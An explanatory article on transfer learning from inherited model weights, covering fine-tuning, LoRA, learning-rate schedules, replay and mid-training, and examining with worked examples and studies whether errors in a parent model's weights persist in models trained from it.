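# Transfer learning from inherited weights, and whether earlier errors persist

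## What a new model inherits when it starts from old weights

Transfer learning means using what a model learned on one task to help with another. In neural networks, this usually means inheriting weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that determine a network's behaviour. A developer starts a new training run from an earlier model's weights instead of from random values. The practice is very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them, and traced which ones descend from which. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants, in a family tree five generations deep. Of the eighteen models derived directly from it, thirteen store IBM's weights in a more compact form and five were trained further.

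Reuse on this scale saves a great deal of computing. But the earlier model may have learned things that are false, and a new model that starts from its weights might inherit those mistakes. The old weights might also be a poor starting point for further learning, even if they contain no particular mistake.

### How training sets the weights

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output for a given input. Large language models have billions of weights, but an example with one is enough to show how training works.

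Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight, w. It is trained on two trips, a one-kilometre trip that cost 3 euros and a two-kilometre trip that cost 6. If w starts at 0, the model predicts a fare of 0 euros for both. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is the squared loss, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the right answers. Here the loss is (9 + 36) / 2 = 22.5 when w = 0, and it falls to zero when w = 3.

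Gradient descent gets from the first value to the second by repeated small corrections. The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. In the taxi example it works out at 5 × (w − 3), which is negative while w is too low. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review written for physicists, give the general rule for one step:

new weights = old weights − λ × gradient of the average loss

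Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With λ = 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 1.5, the second to 2.25 and the third to 2.625, so each step halves the remaining distance to 3. With λ = 0.001, the first step reaches only 0.015. With λ = 0.5, the first step overshoots to 7.5, the second goes back to −3.75, and the error keeps growing.

The rule does not specify the starting weights. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, and *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers sometimes use the phrase as the opposite of transfer learning. The two procedures differ very little. A short training program in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) draws its weights at random, scales them down by a factor of ten, and then runs 500 cycles of prediction, loss, gradient and step. Numbers saved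 from an earlier run could replace the random draw without changing the rest of the program.

With one weight, the starting point doesn't affect the result. A run that begins at w = 5 ends at 3, and so does a run that begins at 0. In a network with billions of weights, the starting point can influence which weights the run ends with, because many different settings can fit the same data about equally well.

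### The stages of training

Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, define pre-training as optimising a network before fine-tuning it and applying it to a particular task. Developers pre-train on the assumption that a model trained on one task can adapt to another, so they don't have to train a large network from scratch where labelled examples are scarce. Most large language models are pre-trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Pre-training produces a base model and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

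Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write it as a function, θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ is the parent's weights, used as the starting values, D is the dataset, c is the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and θ′ is the child's weights. The child can inherit the parent's errors, but no change to the child affects the parent.

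A new model need not inherit all of the old model's weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that copies all of them except those of the final (output) layer, which produces the answer. That layer starts from scratch because the old categories are generally wrong for the new task. The copied weights usually get a smaller learning rate than the new layer, so they tend to change less.

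Continual pre-training trains a base model on a large new body of data, using the same objective as the original pre-training. Mid-training is closely related. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the same next-word prediction, but on high-quality, task-related text instead of the original mass of data, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from datasets of good responses, and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the aim as a model that follows instructions and avoids harmful outputs. Developers can also return to any of these stages later, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats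 continual pre-training, continual fine-tuning and continual alignment as separate problems. "Old weights" may therefore mean the weights of a raw base model or of a finished assistant.

Weights are inherited even within the making of a single model, before anyone else downloads it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at the Allen Institute for AI, for which each later stage of training began from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, produced by the stage before. The developers pre-trained the version with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then did two parallel mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the results, and used a further 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. All this took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more.

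### Weights, data and outputs

A developer can also build on an earlier model without reusing its weights, for example by training a new network on the same data. The new network can learn the same falsehoods from that data, but accidents of the old training run do not carry over, and the developer can correct the data before training.

Another way is distillation, which trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The student receives none of the teacher's weights and can be a much smaller network.

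These routes mix in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses distillation as a way of fine-tuning. A student that already has pre-trained weights gets them from one model and learns from the answers of another, so a mistake it makes could have come from either.

Weight inheritance is distinctive because the new run receives the old run's conclusions without the evidence for them. Suppose the taxi records had come from a car with a faulty meter, and the old run had ended at w = 5 instead of the correct 3. No one could tell from the 5 alone that it was wrong, or whether it was based on two trips or two million.

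Training on new, accurate records would soon bring that 5 down to 3, but only because every new trip has a distance, so the weight affects every predicted fare. Suppose the model also has a second weight, a charge per suitcase, which it wrongly learned as 4 euros from the old records. If no passenger in the new records carries a suitcase, the gradient for that weight is exactly zero at every step, and the weight stays at 4. Finding out where the charge came from would require the old records, and someone with only the weights may not know that there is anything to look for.

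Inherited weights don't record how firmly the earlier data supported each value. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, mention the view that a network's starting weights act as a "prior", the statistician's term for what one believes before seeing new data. But a statistical prior is a whole distribution, whose width shows how firmly the evidence supports an estimate. An estimate based on two taxi trips would have a wider distribution than one based on two million. Inherited weights are a single point, so ordinary gradient descent will move a well-founded weight as readily as a poorly founded one if the new data produce equal gradients for both.

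Weights retain some evidence of the data they were trained on. Ogawa and colleagues base their method on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and that later generations inherit some of this rise. Someone who already has a candidate text can use this evidence to judge whether the text was in the training data, but not whether it is true.

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints along with its final weights, so outsiders can search for the source of a given behaviour, though finding it among trillions of tokens is difficult. However, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

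A weight that was correct when the old model learned it can also be out of date by the time a new model inherits it. If the fare rises from 3 to 4 euros per kilometre, an inherited weight of 3 is wrong even though the training records were accurate. The weight doesn't show when it was learned. Such a change in the data is called distribution shift, which Duarte and colleagues define as a discrepancy between the training data and the data the model is used on.

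### Two claims about lock-in

"Lock-in" is a loose word for what might go wrong, and it covers two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that particular errors survive later training. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) states a strong version of it, that biases in a source model can persist after fine-tuning even when the new dataset does not contain them. A bias here is a systematic error, such as reliance on a feature unrelated to the task, and its survival after fine-tuning is called bias transfer. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but argue that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard inherited errors are to remove.

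To test whether a new model inherits an error, researchers can choose the error in advance, confirm that the source model makes it, and measure it again after the later training. The new model may have learned the error from the later data instead, so researchers can compare it with a model trained from scratch on the same data. If both models show the error to the same degree, there is no reason to attribute it to the inherited weights.

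A model trained from scratch differs from a fine-tuned one in much more than a single error, and it may be worse at everything. A cleaner comparison is to fine-tune two source models on the same data, one with the error and one that is as similar as possible but without it. For large language models, this is often the only comparison that makes sense. A network with random weights cannot learn to write a sentence from a few thousand sample conversations, so training one on them would not show what biases it would have had. However, producing the source model without the error may require a second pre-training run.

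The second claim is about the ability to learn, regardless of any errors in the old weights. Inherited weights might slow learning on new data. This is a loss of plasticity, which is how much a model improves on new data with a fixed amount of training. Inherited weights might also make old abilities easier to lose during later training, which is called forgetting. Neither effect implies the first claim, because a network may learn new data quickly and still keep an old error, and a network that forgets a great deal may lose its errors along with its skills.

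To test whether inherited weights slow learning, researchers need to compare the updated model with a fresh network trained on the same data. Comparing it with its parent is not enough, because an updated model can beat its parent on the new data and still be worse than a fresh network would have been. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) distinguishes four networks: one with random weights, one with pre-trained weights, and the two that result from training each of these on the new task. Negative transfer occurs when the trained network that started from pre-trained weights ends up worse than the one that started from random weights.

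A model with inherited weights has usually seen more data in total than one trained from scratch, which complicates comparing them on "the same data". Ash and Adams address this by making the later dataset include the earlier one. One network trains on half of the data and then on all of it, while the other trains on all of it from random weights. Both have seen every example by the end, so a difference between them cannot come from one having seen data that the other did not.

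The training budget matters too, because a network can learn more slowly without ending up worse. *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation* reported in 2020 that researchers broadly accepted that fine-tuning could speed up training but disagreed about whether it also improved the final result. A comparison that stops both networks after the same number of steps can give a different answer from one that trains each until it stops improving.

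Studying forgetting requires a further comparison, because a network trained from scratch has no old abilities to lose. That network can show how much of an old ability the later data would teach on its own. To establish that one set of inherited weights is especially prone to forgetting, a researcher must give the same later training to that set and to another with a different training history.

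## How training is usually continued from an earlier model

Continued training uses the same cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and step as training from scratch. The developer first decides which saved weights to start from, which of them may change, how large the steps should be and how much of the old data to include. These decisions affect how far the new weights end up from the old ones.

### Choosing the checkpoint

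Developers tend to choose a starting model for its abilities and running costs. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, made its choice. Cursor tested candidates on how well they predicted its private code, their knowledge of programming and how well they kept track of a changing state. It also considered how efficiently it could run them for users. It chose Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model could have passed these tests despite having many false beliefs about medicine or history.

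The developer also chooses which stage of the old model's training to start from. Moonshot announced in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it was releasing the post-trained checkpoint, so the "base model" that Cursor built on may already have been a finished assistant, with habits from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative that leaves the inherited weights as they are and learns a small correction to add to them. A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, the matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

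W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and training changes only these two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. B usually starts out as all zeros, so the product BA is zero too, and the model begins by behaving exactly like the old one.

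But BA can change W in only eight independent directions, however long training lasts. A higher rank raises this limit but requires proportionally more weights. After training, the developer can add BA into W permanently, or keep it separate and swap different adapters on one base model. Removing a separate adapter restores the base model, including its errors.

Developers can also freeze the old weights for only part of a run. DeepSeek did this when it gave its V3.2 model an indexer, a new component that selects which earlier tokens the model should attend to. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company first trained the indexer alone with a learning rate of 0.001, then trained all the weights together at 0.0000073. It probably wanted the indexer to work before its mistakes could disturb the other weights.

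### The optimizer's state and the number of passes

Large models usually train with a refinement of gradient descent. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Leaving out some smaller terms, each step is

change in weight = −λ × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

where λ is the learning rate. A weight whose gradient stays the same therefore moves by about λ per step, whether the gradient is large or small. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves.

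These averages make up the optimizer's state. A company that continues its own run can load them along with the weights, but someone who downloads a model may get only the weights, and the averages then start again from zero. For this reason, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues reset the averages before each new dataset in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). When they also began at the full learning rate, the loss briefly spiked. Raising the rate gradually prevented the spike, but made little difference after 50 billion tokens. Because they always reset the averages, their experiments do not show whether keeping them would have helped.

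The number of passes through the data depends mainly on the dataset's size. Developers often make several passes through a small fine-tuning dataset, because a single pass would give too few training steps. Each extra pass makes the model more likely to memorise individual examples, so developers set some examples aside and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. With large datasets, they try to avoid repetition. Moonshot limited the number of passes for each source of Kimi K2.5's data, and Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same reinforcement-learning prompt twice.

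### Learning-rate schedules

Pre-training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its maximum, often over the first 0.1% to 0.5% of the steps. Under the widely used cosine schedule, it then falls along a smooth curve:

λ = λ_min + ½ × (λ_max − λ_min) × (1 + cos πs)

Here s is the fraction of the decay completed, from 0 to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues used a maximum rate of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, so the rate is 0.000165 halfway through the decay and about 0.00007 three quarters of the way through.

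The cosine schedule forces the developer to fix the length of the run in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule does not. After the warm-up, the rate stays at its maximum for most of the run and falls only in a final phase, for example as

λ = λ_max × (λ_min / λ_max)^s

where s runs from 0 to 1 over that final phase alone. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek describes a long constant phase of this kind. For the smaller of its two V4 models, the rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed at 0.00027 for most of a run of 32 trillion tokens.

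The learning rate has to fall eventually because each step uses only a small sample of the data, so its gradient is partly noise. That noise keeps the weights moving around a good setting until the steps are small enough for them to settle.

A low learning rate slows training too much when there is a lot of new material to learn. In the taxi example, a rate of 0.1 halved the remaining error at every step. At 0.01, each step removes only 5% of it, so halving it takes fourteen steps. Learning is similarly slow at the end of a cosine schedule, where the rate is typically a tenth of the maximum. At that rate, a model may go through a new dataset of hundreds of billions of tokens without learning all it could from it.

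Starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay avoids this problem because training can continue at the same learning rate. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, DeepSeek did this in 2024 when it trained an existing model on six trillion more tokens to improve its coding. Kimi K2.5 started from a "near-end" checkpoint of Kimi K2, perhaps for the same reason. But many downloadable models come only with their final weights, saved after the learning rate has fully decayed. Developers who continue training from these weights have to raise the rate again, and the weights may also be harder to fine-tune.

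### Re-warming and replay

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how to continue training a model on new data. They pre-trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English text collection released in 2020. They then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection drawn partly from the same kinds of source, or about 200 billion tokens of German web text.

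Keeping the learning rate at its low final value caused the least forgetting of the Pile. But the model learned the new data much better when the researchers raised the rate (re-warming) and then lowered it again (re-decaying). Raising the rate without lowering it again worked less well, and on SlimPajama it was worse than leaving the rate low. A higher peak rate helped the model learn more of the new data but also made it forget more of the Pile.

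Replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new, was added to limit the forgetting. The total amount of training stayed fixed, so a run of 100 billion tokens with 5% replay contained 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

The researchers compared the continued models with models trained from random weights on the old and new data together. With 5% replay for SlimPajama and 25% for German, the continued models matched the retrained ones in final loss and in average score on a set of language tests. Continued training also matched retraining when the researchers repeated the English experiment with a model of about 10 billion weights. Retraining took 600 billion tokens for the two English datasets and 500 billion for English and German. Updating an existing model took 300 billion and 200 billion tokens, which is half and 40% as many.

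This is good evidence that reusing weights need not make a model worse overall. It is much weaker evidence about particular errors, because two models can have the same average score when only one still makes a specific old mistake. Replay could help preserve the mistake, since the replayed text includes any falsehoods in the old data. A developer who knows about these falsehoods can remove them before replay, if the old data are available.

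The recipe gave poor results when the researchers divided SlimPajama by source and trained on one kind of text after another, and they suggest mixing the kinds where possible. They also left open what to do when the new text differs so much from the old that the model's way of splitting text into tokens no longer suits it.

There is no standard amount of replay. Ibrahim and colleagues mention one project that used 60% replay over 50 billion tokens of high-quality text, while DeepSeek's coding model used 30%. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend trying several fractions on a small budget, because the differences appear early in training.

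Not every developer raises the learning rate. DeepSeek used a rate of 0.0000073 for V3.2, about a thirty-seventh of the rate it later used for most of V4's training. A low rate may have been enough because V3.2's further training used the same mixture of data as the stage before it. The model had to adapt to a new attention mechanism, but not to an unfamiliar kind of text.

Developers then need to evaluate what the model has gained and lost. They usually measure its loss on unseen samples of both the new and the old data, and test particular skills. Gains can be hard to measure. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software faults in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran the test but 73.0% when Moonshot did, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7. The improvement was clearer on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, where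 the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. Both tests measure programming, so they would not show whether the model had lost other abilities.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

The stages of training a language model are rounds of continued training, and each affects the next. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) studied this effect in mid-training in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They define mid-training as mixing specialised data with some of the general pre-training data, and continued pre-training as switching entirely to specialised data.

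Researchers tested whether mixing specialized material into pre-training matters. They pre-trained small models, with 70 million to 410 million weights, on 128 billion tokens each. They used only general web text for some models and added computer code, mathematics or other specialized material for others. They then applied supervised fine-tuning to all the models and measured the loss on the fine-tuning task and on the original web text.

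For the model with 160 million weights, the results after fine-tuning on Python code were as follows (lower is better):

| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.382 | 5.247 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onward | 2.205 | 5.104 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens onward | 2.283 | 5.373 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A drop from 2.382 to 2.205 means this probability was typically about 19% higher. The model with the mixture forgot the least about web text and learned code best, even though it was trained on only about 23 billion tokens of code, against 45 billion for the model that switched entirely to code.

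But the mixture also started much earlier, so the comparison changes two things at once. When Liu and colleagues delayed the 20% mixture until 105 billion tokens, the loss on Python code was 2.374, hardly better than with no code. That model had seen only about 5 billion tokens of code, so this result is not conclusive either. Liu and colleagues concluded that timing mattered more than the proportions of the mixture. The benefit was also specific to the subject, since mathematical data did not help with Python and general instruction data helped very little.

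Moonshot found a similar effect of timing when it trained models on both images and text. With the total amounts of image and text data fixed, including a small share of images from the beginning gave better results on both visual and text tests than adding a large share near the end. Yet Kimi K2.5 itself started from the weights of a model already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text alone, so its training could not include images from the beginning.

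After mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a scoring rule rates them. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all four are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time.

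Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. If so, the inherited weights would limit what it can achieve. Cursor argues that this isn't true of Composer 2, because training improved both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts. But the best score can improve without any new solutions. If a model finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of finding it in sixteen. If training raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to about 81%, even though the model could already find the answer before training.

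The earlier stages affect how much reinforcement learning achieves. Cursor continued the pre-training of a smaller model for three different lengths of time and then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

### How one release builds on another

Developers also use these methods to build one public release from another, as DeepSeek did with its V3 series. DeepSeek built V3.1 by training the original V3 base checkpoint on 839 billion more tokens, in two phases meant to help it handle longer documents. V3.2 then started from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, an update of V3.1, and trained on another 944 billion tokens. An error in V3's weights could therefore have passed into both later models.

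Moonshot changed the parent model far more when it made Kimi K2.5. It continued training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, as many as K2 had seen in its own pre-training. The part of K2.5 that processes images started from the weights of SigLIP, an existing image model. Moonshot also used responses written by K2 and by K2 Thinking, a version of K2 trained to reason at length, for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. K2 could therefore pass on a mistake through its weights, its responses or both.

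Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of data, mostly code. For the next version, Composer 2.5, the company started again from Kimi K2.5's weights rather than Composer 2's and repeated the process, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Composer 2.5 therefore would not inherit, through its weights, a fault that Composer 2 picked up in Cursor's training, but both models could inherit a fault from Kimi K2.5.

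Less is public about OpenAI's models. The news site The Next Web, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), reported that GPT-5.5 was the company's first model since GPT-4.5 with a newly trained base. If that is right, the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all reused older pre-training. In Alex Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called a forthcoming model codenamed Spud "a new base" and "a new pretrain", and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* later identified Spud as GPT-5.5. His remarks confirm that GPT-5.5 has a new base model, but the claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5 rests on The Next Web's report.

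Developers sometimes train a new model from scratch. DeepSeek appears to have done this with V4, because it describes warming up the learning rate from a low value and training on 32 trillion tokens. It probably did the same with the later V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, lists V4.1 Flash as the first model with a new architecture, trained on images and text together from the start of pre-training. Old weights generally do not fit a new architecture without some conversion.

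### Cost, speed and scarce data

DeepSeek's figures give an idea of how much continuing from an earlier model saves. Pre-training V3 took 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all of V3's training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost roughly 5 to 6 million dollars. At the pre-training rate, the 839 billion tokens that turned V3 into V3.1 would take about 151,000 chip-hours, or around 300,000 dollars. The real figure was probably higher, because long documents take more computing per token, but it would still be a small fraction of the cost of starting again.

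Continued training can use about as many tokens as the original pre-training, as it did when Moonshot developed Kimi K2.5 from K2. Starting from K2 still meant that Moonshot did not have to repeat the first 15 trillion tokens of training.

Reusing weights also saves time. Olmo 3's post-training, for example, took about a fifth as long as the stages before it. A company that repeats only the later stages can release new versions much more often. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under a year, with four other releases in between.

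For many purposes there is also too little suitable data to train a large model from scratch. Liu and colleagues had 12 billion tokens of mathematical data and 3.5 billion of instruction data, but they trained even their smallest model on 128 billion tokens. To avoid repeating this data, they introduced the mathematical data only about a third of the way through training and the instruction data about two thirds of the way through.

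Moonshot had few good examples of a model using tools to examine images, so it fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text examples alone. The model still learned to use the tools on images, and in preliminary tests text-only fine-tuning worked much better than adding the available visual examples. Moonshot attributes this to the earlier joint training, which it says had already connected images with text.

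## Why fine-tuning leaves much of the old solution in place

In the taxi example, the wrong suitcase charge survived because the new records gave it no gradient. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* gives a general version of this argument for linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. The argument is exact for linear models but holds only partly for deep networks, so researchers have had to test how much of the old solution deep networks keep.

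### The linear case

Let x be the list of numbers in an input, w the list of weights and y the right answer. The model predicts w·x, which is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The squared loss on this example is (w·x − y)², and its gradient is

2 × (w·x − y) × x

For a linear model, the gradient on one example is the input multiplied by a single number. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, or a sum of such multiples if the step uses several examples. However long training lasts, the weights cannot move in a direction at right angles to all the training inputs. Such directions always exist when the dataset has fewer examples than each input has numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so fine-tuning a linear model on 10,000 images would leave the weights unchanged along at least 140,528 independent directions.

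Many different weights then fit the new data perfectly. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) notes that in linear regression, gradient descent converges to the fitting solution closest to its starting point. Any other fitting solution lies further off in some direction that the data never touch, and gradient descent has no reason to go there. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write the result as a sum of two parts:

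final weights = P⊥ θ_S + P∥ θ_T

Here θ_S is the vector of old weights and θ_T is the vector of correct weights for the new task. P∥ keeps the part of a weight vector that lies along the new data, and P⊥ keeps the part at right angles to the data.

Suppose a linear model has old weights (1, 4), and the only new example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 2. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (w₁ − 2) × (1, 0), so training raises the first weight to 2 and the second stays at 4. Fine-tuning therefore ends at (2, 4), while training from (0, 0) ends at (2, 0). Both models answer the new example correctly, and they agree on every input whose second entry is 0. But on the input (1, 1), whose true answer is also 2, the fine-tuned model outputs 6 and the other outputs 2.

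Adding the input (1, 1), with answer 2, to the training data removes the inherited error, because (2, 0) is now the only solution that fits both examples. How fast the error disappears depends on how much the faulty weight affects predictions on the new data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error eventually halves about every 18 steps. If the added input were (1, 0.1) instead, halving would take about 1,400 steps. A short fine-tuning run could then end with most of the error remaining, even though the data contradict it.

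Training from zero did better in this example only because the correct second weight is zero. If the true answer for (1, 1) had been 6, the fine-tuned model would have been right and the one trained from zero wrong. The same mechanism that preserves the old error also makes inherited weights useful when data are scarce. Shachaf and colleagues show that the fine-tuned model's expected error depends only on how far the old weights are from the correct ones in the directions that the new data miss, and that directions that vary more in use count for more. An inherited error about suitcases therefore does no harm if no passenger brings one.

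### Where the linear argument stops

Depth alone changes the result. Shachaf and colleagues also studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because later layers rescale the output of earlier ones. If the network was first trained from random weights close to zero, fine-tuning rescales the part of the old solution that a single-layer network would leave unchanged. In the example above, a two-layer network would end at about (2, 4.3), and the result approaches (2, 8) as layers are added. A very deep network would output about 10 on the input (1, 1), so fine-tuning would have made the inherited error worse.

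Freezing the first layer of such a network, a common way to save computation, restricts fine-tuning more. Shachaf and colleagues proved that the fine-tuned model must then be a multiple of the old one. Adding the input (1, 1) no longer helps, because no multiple of (1, 4) gives 2 on both examples. The best compromise gives about 0.5 on one and 2.3 on the other.

Practical networks also apply nonlinear functions between their layers. The gradient for the first layer is still a combination of training inputs, so weights attached to a pixel that is always zero in the new images stay fixed. But later layers take their input from earlier ones, whose outputs change during fine-tuning. Most weights also affect the output for many kinds of input, so training on pictures of cats can change a network's answers about lorries even if the data contains no lorries. These changes may accidentally correct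 an inherited error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The optimizer also affects how far each weight moves. On the input (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the second weight a tenth as far as the first, whereas AdamW initially moves both about equally. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those with no gradient. The effect is typically small in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, ten thousand steps shrink a weight with no gradient by about 1%.

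In deep networks, therefore, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the solution nearest its starting weights or to leave any particular behaviour unchanged. Whether it tends to do either has to be tested experimentally.

### Loss basins

One way to compare two trained networks is to walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. At each point, the weights are

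θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

with α between 0 and 1. If the loss along the line rises above what one would expect from the two ends, there is a barrier between them. If it stays low, the two networks are linearly connected, and researchers describe them as lying in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings with low error.

Two equally good networks can easily have a barrier between them. Suppose the taxi model multiplies the distance by two weights, u and then v. The settings (1, 3) and (−1, −3) both give the correct fare of 3 euros per kilometre, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a fare of zero for every trip.

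Neyshabur and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers. They started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it separately on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. Two networks fine-tuned from the same weights on the same task had no barrier between them, whereas two networks trained from scratch had one even when they started from the same random weights.

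The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the straight-line distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. Each fine-tuned network was about as far from its parent as from the other fine-tuned network.

Although the weights stayed close to their inherited values, some layers' activity changed much more than others'. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the layers' activity using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On X-rays, a fine-tuned network scored 0.62 against the network it started from in the first layer, but only 0.05 in the last block of layers. Most of what survived was therefore near the input, where image networks detect general features such as edges.

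The mistakes of two fine-tuned networks were also more alike than those of a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while the network trained from scratch also failed on many easy ones. This is limited evidence of inherited error, because Neyshabur and colleagues counted mistakes on the new task and did not check whether the parent had made them first. Two networks with the same early features could fail on the same images without having inherited any error.

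The final pre-trained weights were not essential to these benefits. ImageNet accuracy jumped after the 30th and 60th passes through the data, when the learning rate fell, but fine-tuning from a checkpoint just before or just after a jump gave similar results. Later checkpoints improved the fine-tuned network's final accuracy up to about the tenth for sketches and about the sixtieth for photographs and clip art. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that pre-training enters its final basin at some point, after which any checkpoint works about equally well. If so, going back to a slightly earlier checkpoint is unlikely to undo whatever was fixed by entering the basin.

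Barriers between networks trained from scratch arise partly because very different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way but leaves the outputs unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, searched for reorderings, rotations and rescalings that would align two separately trained models. After alignment, the barrier nearly vanished for language models with 160 million weights and was small for models with billions. Distances such as 822 therefore overstate how differently two networks work. Models fine-tuned from one parent usually need no such alignment, because they inherit its arrangement of units.

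This shared arrangement helps when combining fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, identifies a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important condition for success. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the average of two fine-tuned models still lies in the basin.

### One parent, several strategies

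Copies of one pretrained model can end up in different basins after fine-tuning. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned on the same task. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the new output layer.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share words, but this shortcut fails on the second pair. Juneja and colleagues measured how much models relied on it with a separate test made of pairs where it fails.

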